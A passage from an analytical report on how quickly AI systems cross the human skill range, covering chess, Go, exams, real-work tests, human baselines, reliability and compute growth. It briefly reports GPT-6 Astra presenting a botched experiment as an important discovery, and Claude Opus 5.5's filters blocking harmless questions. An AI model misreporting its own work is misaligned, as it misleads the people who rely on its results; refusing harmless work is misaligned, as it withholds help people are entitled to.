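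Progress is uneven even among technical subjects. According to Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, GPT-6 Astra scores 170 for mathematics and 164 for software engineering on Epoch AI's index. On the same index, Claude Fable 5.1 scores 167 for software engineering.

One reader objected to the study's labels, pointing out that average people, skilled generalists and experts are all still employable. The researchers replied that their results concern accuracy on a specific set of closed-ended questions and do not show that AI can replace people in their jobs.

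### Tests on real work

AI scores much lower on tests that use real work. In 2025, OpenAI asked experienced professionals to compare AI's work with other professionals' work on tasks from 44 occupations. They rated the best model's work as at least as good on just under half of the tasks. A model as skilled as the professionals would do at least as well as them on half the tasks or more, so this one was slightly below them.

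Whole freelance projects are harder for AI, which is improving fast but is still well below professional level. For the Remote Labor Index, human judges compare AI's work on projects such as architecture, animation and data analysis with a paid professional's. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* counts a project as automated if the AI's work is at least as good. The best model automated 2.5% of projects in October 2025 and 16.1% in July 2026, according to the newsletter Import AI (2026).

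Epoch AI has tested whether AI models can do the work of its staff. In October 2026 its researchers gave six models 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, data-centre research and research design. Each model had a workspace, a Google account and about as much background information as a new employee would get. It had one attempt at each task, with no human help. The researchers marked its work against a list of everything they would expect from an employee.

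Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, each meeting 65% of these requirements on average. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) still count this as a failure in *We tried to automate Epoch*, because they would have rejected or revised every piece of work. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other AI models but set the limit on their output too low, so 22% of runs produced no answer. It then presented this as an important discovery about the models. In another, Fable 5.1 made a chart too cluttered to read easily, although it had many examples of Epoch AI's style to follow.

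A second round in November included newer models. Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models met the staff standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although they score about the same on Epoch AI's index of test scores. Two Claude models met the contractor standard for analysing a data centre. In research tasks, models tended to reuse existing ideas, rely on their first attempt and miss the most important findings.

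These results fit the fast crossings on examinations. An examination supplies the information a model needs and usually has one correct answer, whereas Epoch AI's tasks require the model to find information, choose between approaches and detect its own mistakes. Hong and colleagues found that models did better at clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than at work that required judgement.

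But the finding that no model met the standard on any task also depends on which tasks the researchers kept. They dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart at the first attempt, and Epoch AI has now partly automated that work. If the researchers keep removing tasks once AI can do them, models could fail every remaining task while taking over more of the job. The standard is also demanding, since a person's first attempt may need revision too. Giving new employees one attempt at each of the same tasks, and marking their work in the same way, would provide a better human baseline.

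## How far does the answer depend on who counts as an amateur and who as the best?

AI took 49 years to cross the whole human range in chess, but most of the one- or two-year crossings on examinations cover only part of the range. Measuring the same part in every domain would reduce the difference in times.

### Moving the end points

The time chess computers took to go from amateur to superhuman falls to 40 years if the count ends at the 1997 match, but it falls further if the count starts at the level of a strong player instead of a beginner. The chess computer Belle reached master level in 1983, with a rating of 2250 on the American list, 23 years before Rybka passed the highest human rating.

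In Go, the answer depends heavily on who counts as a beginner. Someone who has just learned the rules is about 30 kyu, and the best programs had passed that level by 1983, when they played at about 20 kyu. But on one Go server, programs were still between 20 and 15 kyu in 2003. If a beginner is a 15-kyu player, programs took at most about 14 years to go from beginner to superhuman, instead of over 30.

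The choice of opponent matters too. In Go, a weaker player can receive a handicap, which is a number of extra stones placed on the board before the game starts. In 1994, the program that won the World Computer Go Championship lost all three of its games against young players despite receiving a 15-stone handicap. People who knew a program's weaknesses could often beat it even after giving it a large handicap.

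The table compares chess and Go over similar stretches of skill. The strong amateur stretch in Go starts in 2009, when programs playing on the full-sized board first held low dan ranks on a server.

| Stretch of skill | Chess | Go |
|---|---|---|
| Beginner to best human | About 49 years | Over 30 years |
| Strong amateur to best human | 23 years (1983–2006) | 8 years (2009–2017) |
| First win over a grandmaster or professional to a match win over a champion | 9 years (1988–1997) | 5 to 19 months (2015–2017) |

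In 1988 Bent Larsen became the first grandmaster to lose a regular tournament game to a computer, Deep Thought. Kasparov easily beat the same machine a year later, and no computer won a match against him until 1997. In Go, AlphaGo beat Fan Hui only five months before it beat Lee Sedol and 19 months before it beat Ke Jie. AlphaGo also had to improve more, because Fan Hui held only the second-lowest of the nine professional grades, whereas grandmaster is the highest title in chess.

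Chess and Go look less alike when both are measured between the same levels of play. Chess took at most 1.6 times as long as Go from beginner to best, about three times as long from strong amateur to best, and at least five times as long from the first professional to a champion.

In image recognition, raising the standards for both amateur and superhuman performance hardly changes the answer. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* counts a program as a beginner when its error rate is about twice the trained annotator's, and as superhuman when it is half the annotator's. By that definition, going from beginner to superhuman took four years instead of three, from 2013 to 2017.

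The same history gives 14 years for progress from beginner to average in summarising texts, but the task changed during that time. The beginner was a 2005 program that picked out important sentences, and the average performer was a 2019 program that wrote summaries in its own words. The 14 years therefore don't measure progress across a single human range.

### Practice and aptitude

A beginner at Go may have as much talent as a champion and lack only practice. In a forum discussion of *Inference cost limits the impact of ever larger models*, an essay about the cost of running AI, one commenter argued that AI took decades to go from amateur to superhuman at Go only because the range included people who hardly play. They guessed that the median person could reach a few amateur dan with extensive training. If everyone trained that hard, about ten handicap stones would separate an unusually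 weak player from the best in the world.

One handicap stone offsets a difference of roughly one amateur grade, and there are 36 steps from 30 kyu to 7 dan. Ten stones is therefore little more than a quarter of the full range, and practice accounts for most of the rest. If the best professionals are two or three stones stronger than a 7 dan, the ten-stone range starts close to 1 dan. Programs reached that level in 2009, so they took about eight years to cross the range of well-trained players.

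The commenter also guessed that doubling the size of a program like AlphaZero adds about one stone to its strength, so gaining ten stones would take ten doublings, or a program about a thousand times as large. Both guesses are rough. Nobody has had a random sample of adults study Go for years, and the people who choose to do so are probably more talented than average.

In labelling photographs, allowing for practice instead lengthens the time from amateur to superhuman, to at least eight years by Shankar and colleagues' standard. If we count only their five well-practised people, programs entered the human range after early 2015 and had not clearly surpassed it by 2020.

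The right comparison group depends on the question. An estimate of when AI could replace skilled workers should compare it with trained people, because beginners would not otherwise do that work. A measure of how long progress was visible before AI overtook everyone should include beginners.

### Which tasks get compared

A reader commenting on *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* in 2017 pointed out that we compare people with computers only where both have a realistic chance of winning. Nobody holds contests in compiling spreadsheets, which computers would win easily, or in charming voters, which they would have lost badly at the time.

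The well-documented cases leave out tasks at both extremes. Computers passed people at arithmetic almost as soon as they existed, so there was little contest to record. Housework is missing because machines haven't yet surpassed people at it, however long robots take to master it. The full variation in crossing times is therefore probably greater than the documented cases show.

Recent tests are also biased towards short times, because a completed crossing can't have taken longer than the test has existed. By December 2026, that limit is about nine months for a test released in March 2026 and little more than three years for one released in late 2023. Slower crossings on these tests are still unfinished, so they don't appear in a list of completed ones. "One to two years" describes the tests on which AI improved fastest, and the typical time may be much longer.

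There may also be no record of when a program reached amateur level. Poker researchers tested their programs almost entirely against professionals and other programs, so we have to guess when a program first matched an average player.

### Who the human baseline represents

Even when researchers test people, they often test too few or the wrong ones. A 2025 review by Wei and colleagues found that researchers setting human baselines often used small samples or whoever was easiest to recruit, gave people and models different questions, and failed to report how uncertain the results were (cited in Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026, *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*).

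Several of the crossing times depend on baselines with these problems, including the ones for labelling photographs, diagnosing eye disease and language models.

A small sample also understates the best human performance. The best of *n* people chosen at random outperforms, on average, *n*/(*n* + 1) of the population. For 12 people, that is 92%. Even with a sample of 1,000, about eight million people worldwide would be better than the best person tested. Chess avoids this problem because its rating lists cover nearly everyone who competes seriously. Examinations usually have no such list, so AI can surpass the best person tested long before it surpasses the best person alive.

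*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes testing a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, using the same instructions and tools as the AI. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities, asks developers to state how many people were tested, how they were recruited, their qualifications and the resources they could use. These rules would make the average human much easier to define, but they would not identify the best human, because even a large representative sample is unlikely to contain anyone close to that level.

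Romero and colleagues want to replace "human level" with a scale based on the whole world's population. The level of a question is

$$L = -\log_B p$$

where *p* is the share of people who could answer it and *B* is the base of the scale. If *B* is 10, one person in ten can answer a question at level 1, and one in a thousand can answer a question at level 3. They start with results from tests such as PISA, an international assessment of school pupils, and ask a language model to estimate how the rest of the world would do.

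They checked this method by predicting the results of larger groups from those of smaller ones, and report low errors for the best version. But they could not check its predictions for people no test had reached. The scale's highest category also begins at level 5, or one person in 100,000, while the best person among eight billion would be at about level 9.9 on a base-10 scale. The scale could therefore show when AI passes most people, but not distinguish a very good specialist from the best in the world.

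### How reliable the AI has to be

Crossing dates also depend on whether AI has to succeed once or every time. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions meant to be easy for people, such as counting mugs in a picture. The questions come in 136 families, each with an original and three close variants.

Each model tried every question six times. If it was right *c* times, the chance that four tries picked at random were all correct is the number of ways to pick four correct tries divided by the number of ways to pick any four. Multiplying these chances across the four questions in a family gives the consistency score:

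$$\prod_{j=1}^{4} \frac{\binom{c_j}{4}}{\binom{6}{4}}$$

This is a strict standard. A model that gets a question right five times out of six has a single-try score of 83%, but its chance of four correct answers is only a third.

| Who answered | Correct on a single try | Correct on all 16 tries in a family |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
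| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |
| Average human rater | 90.8%, original questions only | Not tested |

The five best models scored 96% to 98% on single tries but averaged 86% for consistency. Twelve of the 18 models meet a standard of 90% on a single try, but only GPT-6.2 Astra meets the same standard for consistency.

GPT-6.2 Astra did well partly because it almost always gave the same verdict on a question, right or wrong. If its mistakes had been random, a 97.8% chance of success on each try would have given it only a 70% chance of getting all 16 right. Claude Opus 5.5 was less consistent, and its safety filters also blocked some harmless questions, which lowered its score by 4.4 points.

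These results do not show that models are less reliable than people. The human raters did not answer the same question repeatedly, but the average rater's consistency score could not exceed their single-try score of 90.8%, because someone who gets all 16 tries right must have got the original question right. If the raters' mistakes were random slips, the consistency score would be only about 21%. GPT-6.2 Astra is around the upper limit, and the other leading models may well be more consistent than the average rater.

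The way Kelly and colleagues chose the questions makes the comparison harder to interpret. They kept only questions that at least one of a panel of mostly older models had failed, which probably lowers the scores of newer models. They also dropped questions that fewer than three of four human raters had solved, which raised the raters' average from 80.3% to 90.8%.

The crossing date also depends on the mix of questions. On the original questions, before the researchers removed those that people found hard, the raters did best on vision and worst on mathematics and following exact procedures. Models showed the opposite pattern, so a test with more vision questions would give a later crossing date. Romero and colleagues argue that people and AI tend to fail on the same questions when researchers measure difficulty well. Kelly and colleagues found the reverse, perhaps because they selected questions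 that fool models.

Requiring consistency need not delay the crossing for long. GPT-6 Astra scored 96.8% on single tries but 83.4% for consistency. GPT-6.2 Astra, released less than four months later, passed 90% on both. That delay is short compared with the decades between the different end points in chess, though consistency may take longer in work with many steps.

### Using the same definitions in every domain

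Without any adjustment, the crossing in chess took 25 to 49 times as long as those on recent examinations.

The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab estimates just under five years for language models to go from the average human's level to the top performer's, which is the closest available figure for them to a full crossing from amateur to superhuman. In chess, the average player is rated about 1,350 points below Kasparov's record, and programs improving at their average rate would have needed 32 years to close that gap. That is nearly seven times as long, or ten times if the average human is a beginner at chess.

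We can also compare how long different domains took to gain the same number of points on the rough Elo-type scale, which doesn't require deciding who counts as an amateur or as the best. Language models took about a year to go from 39% on GPQA to 65%, the experts' score. That is a gain of 185 points on this scale, which would have taken chess programs more than four years.

Different definitions therefore explain a large part of the gap between chess and language models, but they still leave chess four to ten times slower. They explain even less of the gap between chess and Go, which grows when we compare only the top of the range. Weak baselines for language models make the exact size of the remaining gap between them and chess uncertain. That gap would disappear only if the top performers were so far above the current estimate that AI needed decades to reach their level. AI's recent proofs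 in mathematics make that unlikely, at least for technical subjects.

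## Does growth in computing power explain the differences?

Even over the same range of skill, chess programs took four to ten times as long to improve as language models. Growth in computing power could explain this remaining difference. The computing power behind chess programs grew by 38% a year, whereas the amount used to train leading language models now grows about fivefold each year.

### A simple model

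Suppose that crossing the human range at a task takes a fixed increase in effective compute, which counts better algorithms as well as more hardware. If the range is *W* orders of magnitude wide and effective compute grows by *g* orders of magnitude a year, the crossing time in years is

$$T = \frac{W}{g}$$

Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, applied this reasoning to a different range, from AI that could readily automate 20% of mental work to AI that could automate all of it. Davidson guessed that this range spans four orders of magnitude, but considered anything from one to eight plausible. At half an order of magnitude a year, crossing four would take eight years if AI did not speed up its own development.

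Effective compute grows when software improves, computing gets cheaper or developers spend more. These effects multiply, so their orders of magnitude add. If software becomes twice as efficient in a year, a dollar buys 1.5 times as much computing and developers spend three times as much, effective compute grows ninefold, or by 0.95 orders of magnitude. At that rate, crossing a range of four orders of magnitude takes just over four years.

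A long crossing can therefore mean a wide range or slow growth. To tell which, we need to know how much an increase in computing power improves skill.

### Chess and Go

Thompson and colleagues used historical records to estimate how playing strength in chess and Go varies with computing power. For chess, they used results against people up to 2006 and from the World Computer Chess Championship after that. They measured computing power by the positions a program examined per second for chess and by operations per second for Go. They then fitted a straight line to ratings against the logarithm of computing power, using 31 observations for chess and 104 for Go.

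| | Chess | Go |
|---|---|---|
| Elo points per tenfold increase in computing power | 242 | 246 |
| Share of the variation in ratings that the line explains | 88% | 49% |
| Typical distance of a program from the line | 180 points | 396 points |
| Growth in computing power, orders of magnitude a year | 0.14 | 0.3 |

The Deep Blue team used a similar figure, 200 points per tenfold increase, when planning the hardware it would need to beat Kasparov. Go programs are much further from the line. Their typical distance from it, 396 points, equals more than five years of growth in computing power, so the line is a poor guide to any single program.

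If each tenfold increase in computing power adds 242 points, crossing the 2,050-point chess range takes about 8.5 such increases. That would take 60 years at the rate computing power grew in chess, but 28 years at the rate it grew in Go. AI Impacts estimates that the crossing in chess actually took 49 years.

The 11 extra years come from the start of the range. If the fitted trend starts in 1957, when the data begin, it rates that year's programs at about 1,180, nearly 400 points above the unsourced estimate of 800 for Bernstein's program. Getting from 1,180 to Kasparov's record takes 6.9 orders of magnitude more computing power, or 49 years of growth. The exact match is partly luck, given the margins of error. Either the estimate for Bernstein's program is too low, or the earliest programs improved faster than the straight line implies.

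This agreement is weak evidence for the model, because Thompson and colleagues fitted the line to the same history that it reproduces. Tasks outside the data are a better test. In labelling photographs, the human range was only about 256 points wide on a comparable scale. If each point requires the same proportional increase in computing power as in chess, crossing that range takes 1.1 orders of magnitude more computing power, or just under four years at Go's growth rate. Programs took three years. But nobody knows whether a point requires the same increase in both tasks.

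Growth in computing power poorly explains progress on diabetic retinopathy. Programs took twenty years to close a small gap to expert level, even though computers became far more powerful in that time. More computing power helps only if researchers have a method that can use it.

### Why the records can't separate hardware from software

Computers and algorithms improved together, so the 242 points per tenfold increase in computing power on Thompson and colleagues' line include the effect of any software improvement that kept pace with it. A program from 1990 had more computing power than one from 1970, but its programmers also had twenty more years of ideas to draw on. Thompson and colleagues' measure of computing power also includes some software progress, because more efficient code examines more positions per second on the same machine.

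Two quantities that both rise for decades will appear closely related even if neither affects the other. To check for this, Thompson and colleagues compared not only the levels of computing power and ratings but also their changes from one observation to the next. If computing power drives ratings, unusually large increases in it should come with unusually large gains in rating.

In Go, larger increases in computing power did come with larger gains in playing strength. The estimate fell only slightly, from 246 to 209 points per tenfold increase in computing power, and differences in computing power explained 24% of the variation in gains. In chess, the estimate fell to 93 points, with a standard error of 55, and computing power explained just 3% of the variation. This test can understate the effect of hardware, because programmers may need years to make full use of new machines. Even so,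 the close fit between computing power and playing strength in chess is weak evidence of how much of the improvement came from hardware.

Thompson and colleagues rely mainly on a different argument. Engineers in these fields have run experiments in which more computing power improved results, and organisations have paid heavily for it. This is good evidence that computing power helps, but we can't use it to work out how many of the 242 points are due to computing power.

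### One program on many computers

Running the same program at different speeds can isolate the effect of hardware. Hippke did this in *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020) with Stockfish 8, a chess program from 2016, and described the method more fully a year later in *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*.

The experiment started from a known rating of 3302, which Stockfish 8 had earned examining about 17.5 million positions per move. Hippke played this version against a copy that had half as long to think, and used the Elo formula to convert the result into a rating difference. The slower copy then played one with half its own thinking time, and so on for 12 halvings. Hippke added up the differences to get a rating at each speed, then used speed tests of old computers to estimate when an ordinary desktop could have run the program that fast.

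In the first version of the experiment, Stockfish 8 reached Kasparov's level on a 1994 desktop computer. The second version moved the date to 1997, although its own figures would support an earlier one. It lists a 1995 computer that could examine 6,200 positions a second. On that machine, Stockfish 8 would have had a rating of about 2,980 at 22.5 seconds per move, the pace used for the starting rating. Hippke warns that the speeds of old computers could be wrong by a factor of a few, so the evidence can't support a date more precise than the mid-1990s.

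Desktop programs of the time did not reach Kasparov's level until about 2006. Better software was therefore equivalent to about ten years of hardware progress, which Hippke estimates at two to three orders of magnitude. Stockfish 8 needed to examine only about 83,000 positions per move to play at Kasparov's level, while Deep Blue could examine 200 million every second.

The experiment also shows that the value of extra computing power varies greatly. Single steps are noisy, so the table groups them in fours.

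| Positions examined per move | Rating of Stockfish 8 | Points per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| 4,300 to 68,000 | 1903 to 2802 | 747 |
| 68,000 to 1.1 million | 2802 to 3205 | 335 |
| 1.1 million to 17.5 million | 3205 to 3302 | 81 |

A tenfold increase in computing power improved play about nine times as much at the bottom of this range as at the top. The copy with twice the thinking time scored 87% against its opponent at the slowest speeds but only 52% at the fastest. The steep gains at low speeds may also explain why the straight line doesn't fit the earliest chess programs.

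Ratings from games between versions of one program tend to exaggerate differences in strength. Stockfish 3 and Stockfish 13 differ by 631 points in such games, but by only 379 on a list where they play many different programs. The true curve is therefore probably flatter, and Stockfish 8 may have been even stronger on old computers than Hippke estimated. The curve's shape also varies between programs. In a similar test of Houdini 3, the gains began to shrink only at about four times as many positions per move.

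Ratings rose steadily for half a century, despite such sharply diminishing returns for any one program, because programmers kept finding ways to use the extra speed. Hippke's *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021) reports that Stockfish 3, from 2013, needed 32 times as much computing power to match Stockfish 13, from 2021. Good desktop processors became only about eight times faster in those years. Giving the old version that eightfold increase closed 30% to 50% of the gap, depending on which rating difference is used, so software accounted for the other 50% to 70%. Hippke tested only fast games.

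Over eight years, software added 1.5 orders of magnitude to effective compute in chess, and hardware added 0.9. Effective compute therefore grew by about 0.3 orders of magnitude a year, more than twice as fast as computing power alone had grown over the longer period.

The division between hardware and software progress is somewhat artificial. In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* (2021), the AI researcher Paul Christiano offered prizes for experiments to show how much software progress consists of adjusting programs to faster machines. Some methods are useful only on new hardware. Hippke found that Leela Chess Zero, which relies on a neural network, needed about twice as much computing power as Stockfish 8 to reach a rating of 3000 on a 1990s processor. Neural-network programs can outperform the older type on new hardware, but nobody could have tested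 their full value in 1995, even if they had thought of the method.

### Hex

Even Hippke's comparison covers only a few of the many ways chess programs differ. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) reports a cleaner experiment with Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing pieces, each trying to connect opposite sides of the board. The rules are simple, and changing the size of the board makes the game easier or harder.

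Jones trained about 200 neural networks with AlphaZero's self-play method, on boards from 3 by 3 to 9 by 9. The networks varied in size and length of training. Jones saved copies during training and had the copies for each board size play one another, 1,024 games per pair. An existing program can play perfectly on boards up to 9 by 9, so the ratings had a fixed maximum.

A tenfold increase in training compute added about 500 Elo points on every board size, until the networks approached perfect play. A player with twice its opponent's training compute won about two-thirds of the time. Each one-step increase in board size multiplied the computing power needed for perfect play by seven. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) reports that Neumann and Gros found similar relationships in two other board games, Connect Four and Pentago.

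These results support the central idea of the model. With the algorithm fixed, skill rose steadily with the logarithm of computing power, and a harder version of the game needed a predictable amount more computing power. The sevenfold increase needed for a board one step larger is 0.85 orders of magnitude. That would delay perfect play by six years at the rate computing power grew in chess, or three years at the rate it grew in Go.

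But a tenfold increase in computing power adds twice as many points as it does in chess. If chess programs had gained 500 points per tenfold increase, the human range would have been only 4.1 orders of magnitude wide, and crossing it would have taken 29 years instead of 60. An estimate for one game based on the rate in another can therefore be off by a factor of two. Part of the difference may arise because Jones varied the computing power used in training, while Thompson and colleagues measured the power used during play.

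Computing power used in training and computing power used during play can partly replace each other. Jones found that a network given ten times as much training could play equally well with about a fifteenth of the computing power during the game. This partly justifies comparing chess programs, which used most of their computing power during play, with modern systems that use huge amounts in training.

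Algorithms also improve in jumps. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) introduced KataGo, which learned Go through self-play with about a fiftieth of the computing power of comparable methods. It overtook the final version of ELF OpenGo after 19 days on fewer than 30 graphics processors, whereas ELF had used thousands for two weeks. Computing power takes almost six years to grow 50-fold at the long-run rate in Go, but KataGo appeared less than two years after AlphaZero.

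### Surges in spending

Computing power can also jump when someone pays for more of it. Thompson and colleagues estimate that AlphaGo used roughly 7,500 times as much as Deep Blue, because it had about 75 times as many processors and each was about 100 times better. They had to guess how many processors AlphaGo's chips were equivalent to, and they think the total is more likely too low than too high.

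Chips became 100 times better in twenty years, which accounts for two of those 3.9 orders of magnitude. Buying more chips accounts for the other 1.9. If DeepMind had used only as many processors as Deep Blue and waited for chips to improve at the same rate, it would not have had AlphaGo's computing power until about 2035, though better software would have shortened the wait.

The cost of chess systems peaked in 1996 and 1997, when Deep Blue played the world champion, Garry Kasparov, and then fell. IBM's spending allowed Deep Blue to beat him about nine years before desktop programs reached his level. The cost of Go systems peaked in 2008, when MoGo's developers ran the program on supercomputers, and again in 2016, when AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol.

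The timing of spending helps explain why Go programs moved through the top of the human range much faster than chess programs. Spending on Go surged while programs were improving from strong amateur to champion, whereas spending on chess surged and then fell back several years before a program's rating passed the human record.

Spending can't explain all of AlphaGo's speed, however. At 246 points per tenfold increase in computing power, the program's gain of about 363 points in five months of 2017 would have taken 30 times as much computing power. Better training methods are a more likely explanation for most of the gain.

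### How fast effective compute is growing now

Computing power is now growing much faster than it did in either game. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that the computing power used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020 (90% interval four- to sixfold), or by 0.7 orders of magnitude a year. Chip performance per dollar has improved by only 49% a year, or 0.17 orders, while training costs have risen 3.5-fold a year, or 0.54 orders. About three-quarters of the growth therefore comes from higher spending.

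The table applies these rates to a range as wide as the one in chess.

| Growth in computing power | Orders of magnitude a year | Years to cross 8.5 orders |
|---|---|---|
| Chess programs, 1957–2019 | 0.14 | 60 |
| Go programs since 1990 | 0.3 | 28 |
| Training of leading language models since 2020 | 0.7 | 12 |
| The same, if it slowed to the growth in chip sales | 0.4 | 21 |
| The same, if spending stopped growing | 0.17 | 50 |

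Training compute for language models has grown five times as fast as computing power did in chess. That is enough to explain the lower end of the remaining four- to tenfold gap between chess and language models.

Twelve years is the right figure if software contributes about the same share of the growth in effective compute now as it did in chess. Adding recent software progress to the 0.7 would cut the 12 years to about five, but it would count software twice, because chess programs' software was also improving as they crossed those 8.5 orders of magnitude. Software's share was 63% in Hippke's comparison of two versions of Stockfish, and Epoch AI's best guess for software implies 59% for language models. Both figures are very uncertain.

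Estimates of software progress in language models vary enormously, partly because they cover different things.

| Source | What it covers | Reduction each year in the computing power needed | Orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* | Improvements to the learning algorithm since 2018, apart from the Transformer | About 1.3-fold | 0.1 |
| Epoch AI, late 2025 | Leading models, judged on many tests | 6-fold | 0.8 |
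| Epoch AI, early 2026 | Best guess for all training | 10-fold | 1.0 |
| MIRI | The cheapest model yet to reach a given level | 60-fold | 1.8 |

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives an 80% interval of twofold to 50-fold around its guess. The high figure, from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, covers models catching up with a level that others may already have reached. Catching up is easier because developers can train a new model on a stronger model's answers. The lowest figure, from *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), leaves out better training data, which its author considers a major source of improvement.

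Even a perfect estimate of past software progress might not predict what happens when computing power grows more slowly. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues examined an earlier estimate that algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed important innovations from small models one at a time and surveyed the literature on others, but could account for less than a 100-fold gain. Most of the rest came from the switch from an older design to the Transformer, which today's language models use. The Transformer's advantage over the older design grew from 6-fold to 26-fold when they increased training compute 30-fold.

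Much of what looks like a steady flow of new ideas may therefore be a few old ideas that help more as models grow. Gundlach and colleagues had to extrapolate from their experiments to models millions of times larger, so the exact share is uncertain. But if they are broadly right, slower growth in computing power would also slow the measured progress in software.

For language models, we can estimate a crossing time without assuming that the range is as wide as in chess. Epoch AI looked at three families of Meta's Llama models. Within each family, Meta trained the models with the same recipe but different amounts of computing power, so comparing them isolates the effect of computing power, much as Hippke's experiment did. On average, a tenfold increase in computing power raised capability by 0.39 points on Epoch AI's scale.

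Computing power grows by 0.7 orders of magnitude a year, which adds 0.27 points a year. Epoch AI estimates that software adds about 0.30 more, and the total of 0.57 is close to the 0.55 points a year that the best models actually gained. On the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's version of the scale, the average human and the top performer are about 4 points apart, so crossing that range at this rate would take about seven years. The Lab estimates just under five years because it fitted a steeper trend. The two versions use different sets of tests, so their points may not be exactly equivalent.

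Four points are equivalent to about ten orders of magnitude of effective compute. In chess, crossing the range took about seven orders of magnitude of computing power, and by Hippke's estimate software probably contributed at least two more. The two ranges may therefore be about equally wide in effective compute. If so, language models are crossing theirs faster because their effective compute is growing by about 1.5 orders of magnitude a year, several times the rate in chess.

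Capability has recently tracked training compute less closely. In early 2026, Epoch AI noted that models had kept improving over the previous year even though training compute had grown little, and suggested that better data was the most likely reason. A model of crossing times based only on computing power would not have predicted that progress.

Spending on computing is still rising fast. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Anthropic's computing budget is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, but the total computing power of the chips sold each quarter is growing only 2.5-fold a year. The leading companies can outpace that growth only by taking a larger share of the world's chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*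 projects that they could have a much larger share within a few years, after which their growth would depend more directly on how many chips manufacturers can make.

Longer training runs also account for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. Epoch AI estimates that runs longer than about nine months are not worthwhile, because the developer would do better to wait for newer chips and methods. On current trends, training runs for the leading models will reach that limit in about 2027. Companies could compensate by using more chips at once, but growth in training compute would then depend even more on spending.

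## Do simulators and automatic scoring shorten the crossing?

More computing power helps only if a program has something to practise on. Programs learned to diagnose eye disease from images that doctors had graded, and faster computers did not produce more of those images. A Go program can generate its own practice games, so extra computing power gives it more experience. Crossings might therefore be shorter in tasks that a computer can reproduce and score by itself.

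### What a simulator provides

A simulator is software that reproduces a task quickly and cheaply enough for an AI to practise on it. For a board game, the rules are enough to build one. A program that lists the legal moves and recognises a won position can run any number of games without a human opponent and give the exact result of each. The only expense of losing a game is the electricity used to play it.

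Practice in the real world is much less informative. Waymo's cars have so few injury crashes that even a large fleet gathers few examples of the worst mistakes. In a simulator, a program can crash a thousand times in an afternoon without hurting anyone. But the practice is useful only if the simulated roads resemble real ones closely enough. Chess programs don't have this problem because simulated chess has the same rules as real chess.

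### How AlphaGo Zero learned Go

Samuel's draughts program was already practising against a copy of itself in the 1950s. AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind announced in October 2017, learned Go through self-play, without any human games. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes how it worked.

The program has a single neural network, which starts with random weights. Given a position, the network outputs a probability for each possible move and a forecast of the result, from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. Before each move in a practice game, the program runs a Monte Carlo tree search of 1,600 rounds, which takes about 0.4 seconds. The search uses the network's outputs to choose which moves to explore and to evaluate the positions it reaches.

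The search devotes more rounds to some moves than to others, and *π* is the share of rounds each move receives. These shares are usually a better guide to strong moves than the network's own probabilities, because the search has looked ahead. The program chooses its moves according to *π* until the game ends. The rules then determine the result *z*, which is 1 for a win and −1 for a loss.

Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce

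$$(z - v)^2 - \sum_a \pi_a \log p_a$$

plus a small penalty for large weights. The first term measures the error in the forecast. If the network's forecast was 0.2 and the player won, the term is (1 − 0.2)², or 0.64. The second term is smallest when the network's probabilities match the search's shares. If the network gave a move 10% and the search then spent 60% of its rounds on it, training raises the 10%.

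The new network plays 400 games against the best one so far and replaces it by winning more than 55%. A better network makes the search stronger, and a stronger search gives the next network better examples to learn from.

A single program, AlphaGo Zero, went from beginner to superhuman at Go in about a day and a half of training. After three hours it captured stones greedily, much like a human beginner. After 36 hours it was stronger than the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol, and after 72 hours and 4.9 million practice games it beat that version 100–0.

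The researchers also trained an identical network on human games. It predicted experts' moves better than the self-play program did, but the self-play program was beating it within 24 hours. Because the two networks had the same design, this is the clearest evidence that a simulator can be more useful than human examples.

The three days of training do not include the earlier research that made them possible. Tree search dated from 2006, and the network's design came from image recognition, where ResNet had used it in 2015. Silver and colleagues found that this design added over 600 Elo points compared with the older networks in AlphaGo, and that merging AlphaGo's two networks into one added about 600 more. Each change was equivalent to about seven years of progress at Go's long-run average of 84 points a year.

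Two programs before AlphaGo Zero, NeuroGo and RLGO, also learned Go through self-play but reached only a weak amateur level. All three could simulate games using the same rules, so the simulator cannot explain why AlphaGo Zero did so much better.

### AlphaZero's nine hours

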